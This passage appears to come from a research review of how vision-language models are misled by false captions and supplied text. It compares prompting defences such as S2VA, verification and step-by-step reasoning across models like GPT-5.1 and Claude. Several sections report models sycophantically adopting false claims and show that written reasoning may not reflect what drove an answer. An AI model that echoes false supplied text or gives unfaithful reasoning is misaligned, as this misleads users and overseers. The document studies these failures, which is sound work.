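
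Both studies also show how much a single word can change a model's answer. When Golovanevsky and colleagues asked three open models about the colour of "this" recoloured object, the models gave the picture's colour 82–84% of the time. When asked about "most" objects, they gave the memorised colour 38–47% of the time. Lai and Huang's scoring would mark those memorised answers wrong, so the models could have scored at most 53–62% on the second version. The change of wording would have lowered their scores by at least 20 to 31 points, even without any supplied text.

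But these models often answered from the image despite the word "most", so GPT-5.1 may not have taken every question literally either. Larger models seem to follow such words more closely. When asked what colour an object "usually" is, the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the memorised colour for 17.7% of the recoloured images, and the 7B version for 55.7%. For PaliGemma, the share rose from 32.4% in the 3B version to 44.6% in the 10B version. GPT-5.1 is probably much larger than any of these, but two model families are weak evidence for how it would behave.

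### How much the wording could explain

GPT-5.1's scores with other texts make a literal reading more plausible. All of these scores are for the unusual images. The first comes from a prompt that asks the question about the image alone, and the others from the joint prompt.

| Supplied text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 26.3% |
| Accurate description of the unusual scene | 17.8% |
| False, hedged ("The scene resembles a woman holding balloons") | 39.1% |
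| False, shortened ("A woman is holding a bunch of balloons") | 48.3% |
| False, original version | 7.9% |

GPT-5.1 gave the scored answer only about a quarter of the time without any text, and even less often when given a sentence that correctly described the scene. In one item, the accurate text mentions ice cream in a microwave, and the question is what food people usually heat in one. A true sentence about ice cream seems unlikely to mislead a model that was trying to identify the food in the picture. A model that took the question literally would answer "leftovers" with or without the sentence.

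This reading also fits the finding that milder false texts produced higher scores than the accurate text. The joint prompt's instruction to prefer the image applies only when image and text conflict. It therefore points the model towards an answer from the picture when the text is false, but when the text is accurate, nothing in the prompt suggests that "usually" should mean "in this picture".

Several of the better prompts remove this ambiguity by asking for an answer about the specific image. These are verification, the warning about fabricated text, the visual-priority instruction and evidence separation. S2VA's arbitration prompt is the most explicit, asking for the truth about the image instead of general world knowledge, and for an answer "based on this image instance rather than what is typical". For the soup question, this practically tells the model how the judge will mark its answer.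 The joint prompt and both describe-then-answer prompts, which contain no such instruction, have the three lowest scores.

The visual-priority instruction scored 42.6 points higher than the joint prompt, although both tell the model to prefer the image. The visual-priority instruction mainly adds the phrase about the specific image and a warning that the text may be misleading. Clarifying the question could therefore account for any share of the gain, up to all of it, and the warning would account for the rest.

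With accurate text, S2VA scored 79.4%, a gain of 61.5 points over the joint prompt. With the original false text, the gain was 76.3 points. Accurate text contains no false claim to hide or reject, so up to about four-fifths of the gain with false text may have nothing to do with misleading text. Some of it could come from overcoming a memorised prior, as when a model fails to notice a fork because it expects a spoon. The available scores can't distinguish that case from one where the model saw the fork and answered the question it was asked.

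On the ordinary images, two-call describe-then-answer raised GPT-5.1's accuracy with false text from 39.1% to 55.3%, a gain of 16.2 points, compared with 3.9 on the unusual images. This difference would fit the explanation that describing the image helps, but a literal reading of the question cancels most of the benefit when the usual answer differs from the visible one. However, the questions about ordinary images may also have wording problems. One asks which common pet is often found relaxing on a rug. The scored answer is a shepherd dog and the false text describes a cat, but either animal would be a reasonable literal answer.

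### What the wording can't explain

False text clearly reduced accuracy in this study. GPT-5.1 got 26.3% of the unusual images right without text and 7.9% with the original false text, so at least about 70% of its initially correct answers became wrong. The questions were the same in both runs, and the joint prompt's instruction to prefer the image should have raised accuracy if it had any effect.

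Accuracy was 40.4 points higher with the shortened false texts than with the originals, which is also too large a difference for the question wording to explain. The shortened texts kept the central false claim, but the originals were longer and more specific, and 66.5% of them made an assertive claim about the image, compared with 5.0% of the shortened texts. Lai and Huang changed these features together, so it isn't clear which one lowered accuracy.

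The wording also cannot easily explain the 20.5-point gap between S2VA and the version whose first call saw the text, because both used the same arbitration prompt, with the same instruction to answer for this image. It cannot easily explain the 23.0-point gap between evidence separation and the visual-priority instruction either. These smaller gaps are better estimates of what hiding the text and separating the evidence contribute than the gains over the joint prompt, even though the prompts differ in other ways.

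An instruction to answer for the specific image is neither sufficient nor necessary for a higher score. Verification included it and reached only 43.9%. A prompt for step-by-step reasoning left it out and reached 48.1%, although that prompt included a warning about misleading context and an instruction to check the facts against the image. The literal-reading explanation is an inference from the printed prompts and scores, and it can't fully explain the results.

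Rerunning the joint prompt, evidence separation and S2VA with reworded questions would show how much the wording matters. For example, "What utensil is typically used to eat soup from a bowl?" could become "What utensil is in the bowl of soup in this picture?" If GPT-5.1 had mostly been answering the original questions literally, the joint prompt should improve sharply and the gap should narrow, whereas the gap should remain if the false text had been the main problem.

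Developers can easily make the same change to their own questions. A question about the picture should mention the picture, whatever prompt surrounds it. Developers also need to rewrite S2VA's arbitration prompt for applications where users ask what is normal. Someone who uploads a photograph of an odd traffic signal and asks how signals are usually arranged does not want a description of the photograph.

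### Cost and practical limits

S2VA makes two calls in sequence, because the second needs the description from the first. The descriptions averaged roughly 100 tokens, and Lai and Huang measured a total response time about 1.5 times that of the joint prompt. They give no general figure for the price, which depends on the provider's rates and any discount for repeated input. The second call doesn't resend the image, so its input should be small.

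Evidence separation needs only one call, though the lists make its output longer. It scored 10.7 points less than S2VA, or about 53 of the 499 images, but it is much easier to use because anyone can add its four instructions to an ordinary message. To hide the text properly, the application has to identify the supplied text in its input and keep it out of the first call. Someone using a chat program could send the image and question first, then start a new conversation with the description and the text. If they continued in the same conversation, the image would still be available in the second step, unlike in the set-up Lai and Huang tested.

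Hiding the text also removes any help it could have given in describing the image. A caption might identify an unfamiliar tool or a rare bird that the model would otherwise describe only in general terms. Lai and Huang report that in many of S2VA's remaining errors, the model recognises the scene but reports too broad a category. The second call can't look at the image again, so it has to rely on the text or guess.

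Lai and Huang present the study as a controlled stress test rather than an estimate of how often such errors occur in practice. Their unusual images are synthetic, each text is a single generated sentence, and the scoring treats the image as always right. They note that real images can be ambiguous, poor or deceptive, so it may be better to point out the disagreement or ask for clarification in those cases. The prompts also rank differently with other models and with false texts from another generator, so GPT-5.1's score of 84.2% can't be assumed to hold in other settings.

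## Does asking the model to check its answer or reason longer catch the error?

Unlike a describe-then-answer prompt, a verification prompt asks the model to answer first and then check its answer against the image. Step-by-step reasoning asks for intermediate steps before the answer. Both give the model more chances to detect a mistake but also to repeat it, because whatever misled it the first time is usually still in the prompt.

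### How Chain-of-Verification works

The best-known verification prompt comes from research on text-only language models. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had the model draft an answer, write questions to test the facts in the draft, answer those questions, and then revise the draft. In one example, the model's draft list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton. One of the checking questions was where she was born. The model answered "Chicago" and left her out of the revised list.

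The model gets no new information, but it can still correct itself because a short, specific question is easier to answer than a request for a long list. Llama 65B got only about 17% of the names right when asked to list people of a given profession born in a given city, but about 70% of its answers were right when it was asked about each name separately.

They also varied what the model had in its context while answering the checking questions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in one response, with the draft still in its context. In the two-step version, a new call receives the questions without the draft. The factored version also leaves out the draft, and it uses a separate call for each question so the answers can't influence each other. For biographies, they also tried adding calls that compare each answer with the draft before the model revises it.

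| Version | Draft visible during the check | People by birthplace: share of names right | Wikipedia categories: share of names right | Biographies: factual accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | No check | 17% | 12% | 55.9 |
| Joint | Yes | 29% | 15% | 60.8 |
| Two-step | No | 36% | 21% | Not tested |
| Factored | No | 32% | 22% | 63.7 |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | No | Not tested | Not tested | 71.4 |

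Hiding the draft improved all three tasks. Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute this to language models' tendency to repeat what is already in their context, including their own errors. On biographies, hiding the draft added only 2.9 points to the joint version's score, while explicitly comparing the new answers with the draft added another 7.7. An independent answer is more useful when the model then has to say whether it contradicts the draft.

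Checking also removed correct answers. On the birthplace lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but also the average number of correct ones from 0.59 to 0.38. Open questions worked slightly better than yes/no questions, with 22% precision against 19% on the Wikipedia categories. The researchers observed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true. For an image, "What is in the bowl?" is therefore probably a better check than "Is there a spoon in the bowl?"

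### Checking a draft against an image

When a VLM has supplied text, both the text and the draft can bias a check. A faithful adaptation would exclude both by giving each checking question qᵢ its own call with only the image:

aᵢ = VLM(V, qᵢ)

The version that Lai and Huang tested on GPT-5.1 does neither. Its second call is

A = VLM(V, Q, C, A₀)

where A₀ is the draft. The prompt tells the model to verify the draft against the image, identify any conflict between image and text, and revise if necessary. There are no separate checking questions, and the false text is in the prompt for both the draft and the check. Lai and Huang call this a proxy for Chain-of-Verification, so its 43.9% accuracy shouldn't count as a result for the original method.

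A check that receives only the image is almost the same as a description written without the text, except that it comes after the draft and concerns a particular claim. GPT-5.1 gained 20.5 points when the call that described the image no longer received the text, so this gain is the closest available estimate of what an independent check would add. However, the prompts with and without the text also differed in their instructions.

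A check that doesn't see the draft answer can still be biased by the same memorised prior. If a fresh call repeats a draft's wrong answer with probability r, the check can expose at most a share 1 − r of such errors. When a false caption caused the error and the fresh call leaves it out, r may be low. When the model says that a five-legged puma has four legs because pumas usually do, r is probably close to 1. This would explain why Vo and colleagues gained only 2.7 points by asking models to double-check their answers about counterfactual images.

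*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification can likewise confirm a text-only model's wrong answer when the model has only its own knowledge to check against, particularly in specialised fields such as engineering. A vision-language model can also check its answer against the image, but the model that gave the answer is the one interpreting the image.

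### Checking with other models

One way to lower r is to have a different model do the checking. In Woodpecker, an early system of this kind, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, used separate vision models to test a VLM's claims. The process has five stages:

1. GPT-3.5 extracts the main objects named in the VLM's response.
2. It writes questions about whether they exist, how many there are, and what they look like or are doing.
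3. An object detector answers the questions about existence and number, and a separate visual question-answering model answers the others.
4. The system turns the answers into statements such as "There is no dog."
5. GPT-3.5 corrects the original response to fit these statements and adds coordinates for the objects.

Yin and colleagues tested it on yes/no questions about whether an object was in a picture. Each setting had 50 images with six questions each, half about objects that were present. These are the results when they chose the absent objects at random:

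| Model | Accuracy: before → after | Present objects recognised: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 86.0% → 87.7% | 84.0% → 78.7% |
| Otter | 72.3% → 86.7% | 91.3% → 78.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 62.0% → 86.3% | 94.7% → 78.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.7% → 85.3% | 34.7% → 77.3% |

Before correction, the four models were spread over more than 30 points in accuracy. Afterwards they were within about two points of each other, and all of them recognised about 78% of the objects that were present. Evidently, the corrected answers came mostly from the detector rather than the original VLM. This helped mPLUG-Owl overall. It wrongly said yes to 106 of the 150 absent objects before correction and to only 8 afterwards, although the number of present objects it recognised fell from 142 to 117. LLaVA was already good at the task and gained five correct answers in 300.

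In a harder setting, the absent objects were ones that often appear with those in the picture, such as a fork beside a plate. LLaVA's accuracy there rose from 73.3% to 80.7%, a larger gain than with random objects. A detector seems less susceptible than a VLM to the expectation that such objects appear together.

None of these questions came with misleading text. The detector wouldn't receive a false caption, but the caption could still influence which objects the system checks. If a caption leads a VLM to write "spoon" when the picture shows a fork, the detector can report that there is no spoon, but it won't look for a fork unless one of the generated questions leads to it. Woodpecker can therefore remove a false claim without finding the right answer. The component models are also old, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current detector would add to a current VLM.

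### Step-by-step reasoning under false text

Lai and Huang also tried a prompt for step-by-step reasoning on all six of their models. It warned that the text might be misleading, told the model to look closely at the image, compare it with the text step by step and prefer the image in a conflict, and then asked for the answer. These are the accuracies on the 499 unusual images with the original false texts:

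| Model | Joint prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Change (points) | Visual-priority instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 48.1% | +40.2 | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7% | 55.1% | +13.4 | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 65.1% | +12.8 | 71.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 39.5% | −9.8 | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 46.2% | −20.5 | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 55.5% | −22.3 | 76.0% |

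Three models improved and three got worse, all by more than chance would explain. The two with the highest scores under the joint prompt lost the most, but the starting score can't fully explain the changes, because Claude and Kimi started three points apart and one improved while the other got worse. Training a model to reason before answering doesn't seem to matter much either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Thinking were both trained to do this, but only Qwen3-Thinking improved.

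The two Qwen3 models were 36 points apart with the joint prompt and less than half a point apart with step-by-step reasoning. Across all six models, the range narrowed from about 70 points to 26. The step-by-step prompt appears to have replaced each model's usual approach with a more uniform one, which helped the models that had been doing badly and hurt those that had been doing well.

The last column gives a fairer comparison, because the visual-priority instruction also warns about misleading text and tells the model to prefer the image. This instruction did better than step-by-step reasoning for every model, although the 2.4-point difference for GPT-5.1 could be chance. Because it asked for a direct, concise answer, even GPT-5.1's 40-point gain with step-by-step reasoning doesn't show that writing out the steps helped.

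Lai and Huang suggest that free-form reasoning can bring out visual evidence but also lets the model rationalise the false text. Another possible explanation is that their questions are ambiguous, and the step-by-step prompt, unlike the visual-priority instruction, doesn't specify that the question is about this particular image. A model that reasons carefully may be more likely to take the soup question literally and answer "spoon". Either explanation could account for a wrong answer, because the false texts agree with the usual answer. Running the step-by-step prompt with irrelevant text would help to separate the two explanations, because there would be no false claim to rationalise.

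The output limit may also have contributed. The researchers allowed 1,024 tokens for these calls, half the limit for S2VA's calls. If any long responses were cut off before stating an answer, that would have lowered the step-by-step scores in particular.

### Does more computation resolve the conflict?

*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "computation" to mean the number of parameters in the model, not longer reasoning. It tested 47 VLMs on images with two competing signals, such as a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". Mean accuracy on the standard tasks was 85.2% when the signals agreed and 56.7% when they conflicted. Large models nearly closed this gap on the simplest tasks.

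On harder tasks, which combined two conflicts, small models performed at chance whether or not the signals agreed. Larger models did better than chance when the signals agreed and worse than chance when they conflicted. A score below chance means that the misleading signal was steering the answers, which can only happen if the model is able to interpret the signal. Increasing a model's size can therefore make it easier to mislead at first, before further increases make it harder to mislead.

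Wang, Li and colleagues compare this with people, who make similar errors when rushed and recover when they have more time. However, the researchers compared different models, which also differ in training, and never gave any model more time. Their results therefore don't show that a given model would resolve more conflicts by reasoning for longer.

In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied response length more directly by comparing eight VLMs trained for reasoning with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. On five perception benchmarks, the reasoning models invented more details or misread more images than their base models, at both three and seven billion parameters. This comparison does not separate the effect of longer responses from the effect of the training.

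To vary length within a single model, they capped the number of reasoning tokens, or added the word "Wait" to make the model continue. A third method changed the model's internal vectors. The researchers averaged these vectors over long reasoning traces, subtracted the average over short ones to get a direction d, and shifted each vector S along it:

S′ = S + α·d

A positive α lengthens the reasoning and a negative one shortens it. With all three methods, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the reasoning got longer. Mathematical questions, such as those in MathVista, benefited from longer reasoning than questions about what was in the picture did. Leaving the reasoning empty lowered accuracy on both kinds, so suppressing the reasoning of a model trained to produce it doesn't solve the problem.

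As the reasoning got longer, the model placed less attention on the image tokens and more on the instruction. Some loss is unavoidable, because attention weights add up to one and every new token takes a share. The shift towards the instruction is more worrying for prompts with supplied text, because the model receives that text in the same part of its input. However, Liu, Xu and colleagues didn't test misleading text. Alzahrani and colleagues got small gains from raising attention to the image, which suggests that attention explains only part of such errors. The perception tests also covered only models built on Qwen2.5-VL and reasoning of at most about 300 tokens.

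### Distracting text and models trained to reason

*Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) inserted distractions into school science questions to make a benchmark of 8,100 items. In one item, the sentence "The Earth is actually flat" comes before a question about whether an object is scratchy or shiny. Some of the added text was contradictory or misleading, and some was irrelevant.

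The models included MM-EUREKA, a version of Qwen2.5-VL with further training in reasoning, and VL-Rethinker, a model trained to reflect on its own reasoning. VL-Rethinker is therefore a test of self-checking learned in training rather than prompted.

| Model | Distracting hint added | Distraction inserted into a useful hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.90% → 78.95% | 87.15% → 84.10% |
| MM-EUREKA-7B | 87.00% → 80.35% | 90.15% → 88.50% |
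| VL-Rethinker-7B | 88.05% → 82.30% | 90.30% → 89.05% |
| o4-mini (probably) | 96.90% → 96.50% | 98.00% → 96.10% |

Training in reasoning made little difference when the hint was only a distraction. VL-Rethinker lost 5.75 points and the ordinary Qwen model lost 6.95. The difference was a little clearer when the distraction was part of a useful hint, where the two reasoning models lost less than two points and the ordinary one lost about three. The last model was very robust, but it is unclear which model it was. It appears in the paper's text as GPT-o4 mini, apparently meaning OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, but in the results as GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model.

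The researchers also tried telling models to ignore irrelevant information. For the two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, this raised accuracy with an inserted distraction from 64.20% to 70.35%, close to its 72.45% without one. It also raised accuracy with an unrelated image from 63.30% to 73.80%, even though that image hadn't lowered accuracy, so the instruction must have helped in some way other than by blocking the distraction. In the same test, the instruction lowered the larger Qwen2-VL's accuracy by about two points.

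These studies suggest that extra reasoning helps most when the model already has the right facts and needs to combine them, as in a mathematical problem. It helps much less when the model has misread the image, because the later steps build on that error. False text C makes this worse because it influences both the written reasoning R, which the model generates from P(R | V, Q, C), and the answer A, which it then generates from P(A | V, Q, C, R).

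### Does the written reasoning show what drove the answer?

R. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared VL-Rethinker's reasoning with and without a distracting hint to see whether the influence of false text was visible there. The two reasoning traces shared 67% of their distinct words on average when both answers were right, and 56% when the hint turned a right answer wrong. A measure of similarity in meaning fell less, from 0.92 to 0.89.

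This is only a correlation, and some of it is almost guaranteed. A trace that ends with "shiny" will use different words from one that ends with "scratchy", whether the reasoning produced the answer or justified one the model was already likely to give. The breakdown behind these figures also seems to cover different questions from the main results, since VL-Rethinker's accuracy without the hint is 92.5% in the breakdown and 88.05% in the main results.

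A reasoning trace can also contain the right observation without affecting the answer. In some of Ahmed and colleagues' conversations, models rejected a forged prescription but still adopted its claim. So a sentence such as "the image shows a fork, which contradicts the text" gives readers something to check, but it doesn't prove that the model relied on the image.

Changing the input gives better evidence of what influenced an answer than reading the model's reasoning. A user can ask the same question in a new conversation without the supplied text. If the answer changes consistently over a few runs, the text was influencing it, regardless of the written reasoning. If the same wrong answer returns, the cause is more likely to be a memorised expectation or a misreading of the image. A developer who can edit the model's reasoning can also test it directly by replacing "fork" with "spoon" partway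 through and letting the model continue. If the answer is still "fork", it didn't depend on that part of the written reasoning.

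## Do the gains hold for other models and other texts?

S2VA, the two-call prompt that hides the text until the model has described the image, raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 7.9% to 84.2% on one set of generated texts. Lai and Huang also tested it on five other models. The table gives accuracy on the 499 unusual images with the original false texts.

| Model | Joint prompt | Visual-priority instruction | Description that sees the text, then arbitration | S2VA | Change from hiding the text (points) |
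|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 50.5% | 63.7% | 84.2% | +20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 80.8% | 81.8% | 86.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7% | 62.3% | 75.6% | 80.0% | +4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% | +8.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 68.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% | −5.2 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 76.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% | +3.5 |

S2VA outperformed the joint prompt on five of the six models, though Kimi gained only 9.5 points. The sixth, Qwen3-Instruct, lost 9.8 points. On both of these models, the visual-priority instruction, which takes much less compute, outperformed S2VA.

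The last column compares S2VA with the version that includes the text in the describing call. Lai and Huang give no confidence intervals for these differences. Treating the two runs as independent gives margins of error of roughly 4.5 to 6 points, so only the gains for GPT-5.1 and Claude clearly exceed chance. Even those gains may be too high, because the describing prompt that included the text also encouraged the model to use it. For most of these models, hiding the text seems to add little once the second call has rules for resolving conflicts.

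The second call helped more consistently. Arbitration scored 19.7 to 44.1 points higher than the context-blind description alone, and all six confidence intervals exclude zero. But it lowered Qwen3-Instruct's score on 52 images and raised it on 150, while no other model's score fell on more than 13 images. In one of Lai and Huang's examples, Qwen3-Instruct correctly named a cricket when it had the image, but S2VA returned "grasshopper or katydid".

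Lai and Huang tested evidence separation and both forms of describe-then-answer only on GPT-5.1. Evidence separation's 65.6-point gain may not carry over to other models, since step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score by 40 points but lowered the scores of three others.

### How often the models followed the text

The models also differed in how many of their errors came from the false text. The first two columns below are the text-following rate and the sycophancy rate with the joint prompt.

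| Model | Joint: agrees with the false text | Joint: agrees with it and is wrong | S2VA: agrees with the false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 89.0% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 54.3% | 48.5% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0% | 37.5% | 9.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23.0% | 16.4% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 14.2% | 10.4% | 12.8% |

GPT-5.1 lost 92.1 points with the joint prompt, 89.0 of them through answers that followed the text. Kimi lost 50.7 points, only 16.4 of them through such answers. About two-thirds of Kimi's loss therefore had some other cause, which a defence against misleading text may not address. S2VA even made Kimi agree with the false text more often. This may be because Kimi wrote vaguer descriptions, which would make its second call depend more on the text, but the published results don't show whether it did.

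### The same images with new texts

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the original texts. As a check, Lai and Huang had GPT-4o write new ones for 100 of the unusual images and tested four of the models on them.

| Model | Joint prompt, false text | Visual-priority instruction, false text | S2VA, false text | Joint prompt, accurate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 84% | 85% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 80% | 85% | 83% |
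| Qwen3-Instruct | 84% | 78% | 68% | 87% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88% | 83% | 72% | 87% |

GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with the joint prompt, compared with 7.9% on the full original set. S2VA still added 17 points, but the visual-priority instruction came within one image of that score. For the other three models, the joint prompt did better than S2VA. Gemini's four-image difference could easily be chance, unlike the 16-image differences for Qwen3-Instruct and Kimi. The visual-priority instruction had raised Gemini's score by 14 points and Kimi's by 19 on the original set, but here both scored lower with it than with the joint prompt.

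GPT-4o may write less persuasive falsehoods, but something else probably changed too. Kimi wrote its context-blind descriptions without seeing the supplied text, yet the score for those descriptions alone was 59.0% here and 32.5% on the full set. That difference is too large to arise by chance in a random sample of 100 images. The 100 images may have been easier than average. GPT-4o may also have rewritten the questions, since Lai and Huang say that the images and scored answers stayed the same but don't mention the questions. Or the judge may have scored similar descriptions differently because it saw the supplied text while marking.

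New questions would matter most, because many of the original ones asked what is usual instead of what the picture shows. Clearer questions would also help explain why GPT-5.1 scored 93.0% with accurate text here but 17.8% on the full set. Testing the original questions and texts on these same 100 images would remove the uncertainty about the sample. Either way, a developer choosing a prompt for Kimi or Qwen3-Instruct from the new results would leave the text visible and use the joint prompt.

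### Stronger and weaker falsehoods

All six models answered under the joint prompt, both with the original false texts and with the milder hedged and shortened versions. They also answered under a plain image-only prompt without any text.

| Model | No text | Original | Shortened | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 48.3% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 65.1% | 64.5% |
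| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 41.3% | 34.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 44.6% | 39.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 48.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 71.3% | 73.9% |

Only GPT-5.1 did worse with the original false text than with none. The other five did best with the strongest falsehood, and Claude's accuracy rose from 8.6% to 52.3%. Claude's gain more likely came from the joint prompt's rule to prefer the image in a conflict than from seeing the picture better. The image-only prompt lacks this rule, and a definite false statement may trigger it best.

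GPT-5.1's results are easier to interpret on ordinary images, where the usual answer is normally right. Its score fell from 64.0% without text to 39.1% with the original, strong false text. The weaker versions did almost no harm, with scores of 62.5% when the falsehoods were shortened and 64.1% when they were hedged.

The versions differ in length, detail and assertiveness at once. Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpful Text Hurts*, varied the content of the text more systematically. They kept the image, question and answer options fixed, and compared an accurate text with four unhelpful kinds:

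- One kind describes the image correctly but has nothing to do with the question.
- Another contradicts the image without favouring any wrong option.
- A third contradicts the image and describes a particular wrong option, without naming it.
- The last is unrelated to both the image and the question.

The text that favoured a particular wrong option did the most harm, lowering accuracy by as much as 53.1% and concentrating the errors on that option. Le and colleagues matched its length to the accurate text's, so length can't explain why their effects differed. A developer who tests a prompt only with vague or off-topic falsehoods will therefore probably overestimate how well it protects the model.

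### Does text contaminate some models and help others?

Lai and Huang propose that supplied text is a "contaminant" for some models, disrupting their reading of an unusual image, and a "scaffold" for others, helping them interpret it. They base this on the effect of accurate text under the joint prompt and on S2VA's gain over the joint prompt for each kind of text.

| Model | Proposed role of text | No text → accurate text | S2VA gain: accurate text | S2VA gain: false text | S2VA gain: irrelevant text |
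|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Contaminant | 26.3% → 17.8% | +61.5 | +76.3 | +49.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Contaminant | 56.3% → 44.1% | +38.1 | +19.7 | +13.6 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Contaminant | 35.7% → 22.0% | +54.5 | +38.3 | +20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Scaffold | 8.6% → 29.3% | +38.4 | +27.6 | +33.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Scaffold | 36.1% → 38.3% | +17.2 | +9.5 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | Scaffold | 56.2% → 60.1% | +8.4 | −9.8 | −11.2 |

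The practical idea is to hide the text from the first kind of model and leave it visible to the second. Lai and Huang suggest that training after the initial phase may determine which kind a model is, since the two Qwen3 models share a base but are of different kinds. They present this as a hypothesis, and the roles as descriptions of behaviour on this benchmark.

Even that description is weakly supported. It rests on only six models, and Lai and Huang assigned the labels after seeing the results. The third column compares an image-only prompt with a joint prompt that adds the visual-priority rule, so it mixes the effects of accurate text and different instructions. Comparing accurate with irrelevant text under the joint prompt would avoid this. The gains for Kimi and Qwen3-Instruct are also small enough to be chance, which leaves Claude as the only clear scaffold case. But Claude started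 at 8.6%, and false text raised its score about twice as much as accurate text did.

The S2VA gains don't fit the scaffold idea well either. Kimi and Qwen3-Instruct both did better with S2VA than with the joint prompt when the text was accurate. If they relied on text to interpret the picture, hiding accurate text should have hurt them most. Instead, Qwen3-Instruct was less accurate with S2VA when the text was false or irrelevant, and Kimi only when it was irrelevant. On the GPT-4o texts, Gemini did slightly better with the joint prompt than with S2VA, despite its "contaminant" label.

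Independent work supports the broader claim that the same text can affect two models in opposite ways. Ahmed and colleagues had a scripted user dispute correct answers about medical scans. Adding the forged prescription to one script raised the share of correct answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned from 45.9% to 89.6%, but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's share from 60.3% to 48.1%. They suggest that the document made Qwen3-VL-8B look at the scan again. When that model's first answer was wrong and the user argued for that answer, it switched to the correct one in 70% of cases with the prescription and 47% without it. The user's messages also mentioned the prescription, so the effect may not come from the document alone.

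Accurate text can also hurt performance outside these two studies. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) reports that accurate descriptions raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 12.8 points but lowered the accuracy of five of the specialised decision models that are the benchmark's main subject.

The same benchmark offers a more useful way to tell where an instruction will work. In a separate question, its 13 models first judged whether a false claim about an image was true, and they rejected it 85.3% of the time. They then did a task with the false claim in the prompt. An image-first instruction lowered their error rate on the task from 32.5% to 25.5%. The rate fell from 27.6% to 19.7% where the model had rejected the claim in the separate question, but only from 59.3% to 58.5% where it had accepted the claim. So the instruction mainly helped models use what they could already see. A developer can ask the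 same separate question to find out whether a model's errors come mainly from misperceiving the image.

### Predicting which questions need S2VA

If S2VA helps on some questions and hurts on others, the ideal system would choose a prompt for each question. Lai and Huang tried this with a learned threshold on five models, using their existing results for ordinary and unusual images and all three kinds of text.

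| Policy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always the joint prompt | 55.8% |
| Router chooses for each case | 71.3% |
| Always S2VA | 75.3% |
| Best prompt for each case, known in advance | 82.2% |

On average, the router was less accurate than always using S2VA. For each of the five models, its accuracy fell between that of always using S2VA and that of always using the joint prompt, so sticking with the better prompt for each model would have beaten it. Choosing S2VA for four models and the joint prompt for Qwen3-Instruct gives an average accuracy of 76.2%, although this choice is based on the same results used to score it.

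A model's own confidence wasn't much help in deciding when to use S2VA. Lai and Huang simulated a rule for Claude that used S2VA only when the describing call's confidence reached a threshold. Varying the threshold from 0 to 0.85 made almost no difference, because nearly all the confidence scores were high. They also tried to use a model's susceptibility to false text to predict how much it would gain from S2VA, but this explained only 16% of the variation between models.

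Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MoGround*, tested seven open models and found a better signal of which answers a caption would change. MoGround pairs images with captions that don't contain the answer, and the models choose among four options. Before adding the caption, the researchers measured the answer margin, the gap between the model's score for the correct option and its score for the strongest wrong one. When they compared an answer that the caption later changed with one that it didn't, the changed answer had the smaller margin 87% of the time on the main set and 92% on a second set.

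This makes sense, since a small change in scores can flip a nearly tied answer. But the measure requires access to the model's scores for each option, and the captions tested were irrelevant rather than false. The measure also doesn't show how the system should answer. Zhou and colleagues report that a router that decides when to trust added context worked only when they specified in advance which items the context would affect.

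### Newer models

No one seems to have published tests of S2VA, evidence separation or describe-then-answer against false text on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.5 or later models. The closest result is from the pilot by Lee and colleagues, in which a visual-priority instruction made GPT-5.5 switch answers less often on chest X-rays, but about two in five of its initially correct answers still became wrong.

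Newer models still follow misleading text when they have no such defence. In the same X-ray benchmark, misleading preliminary notes cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy from 28.3% to 10.4% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 21.2% to 11.7%. When the notes changed a correct answer, the new answer matched the false finding 88.5% of the time for Gemini and 84.2% for Claude.

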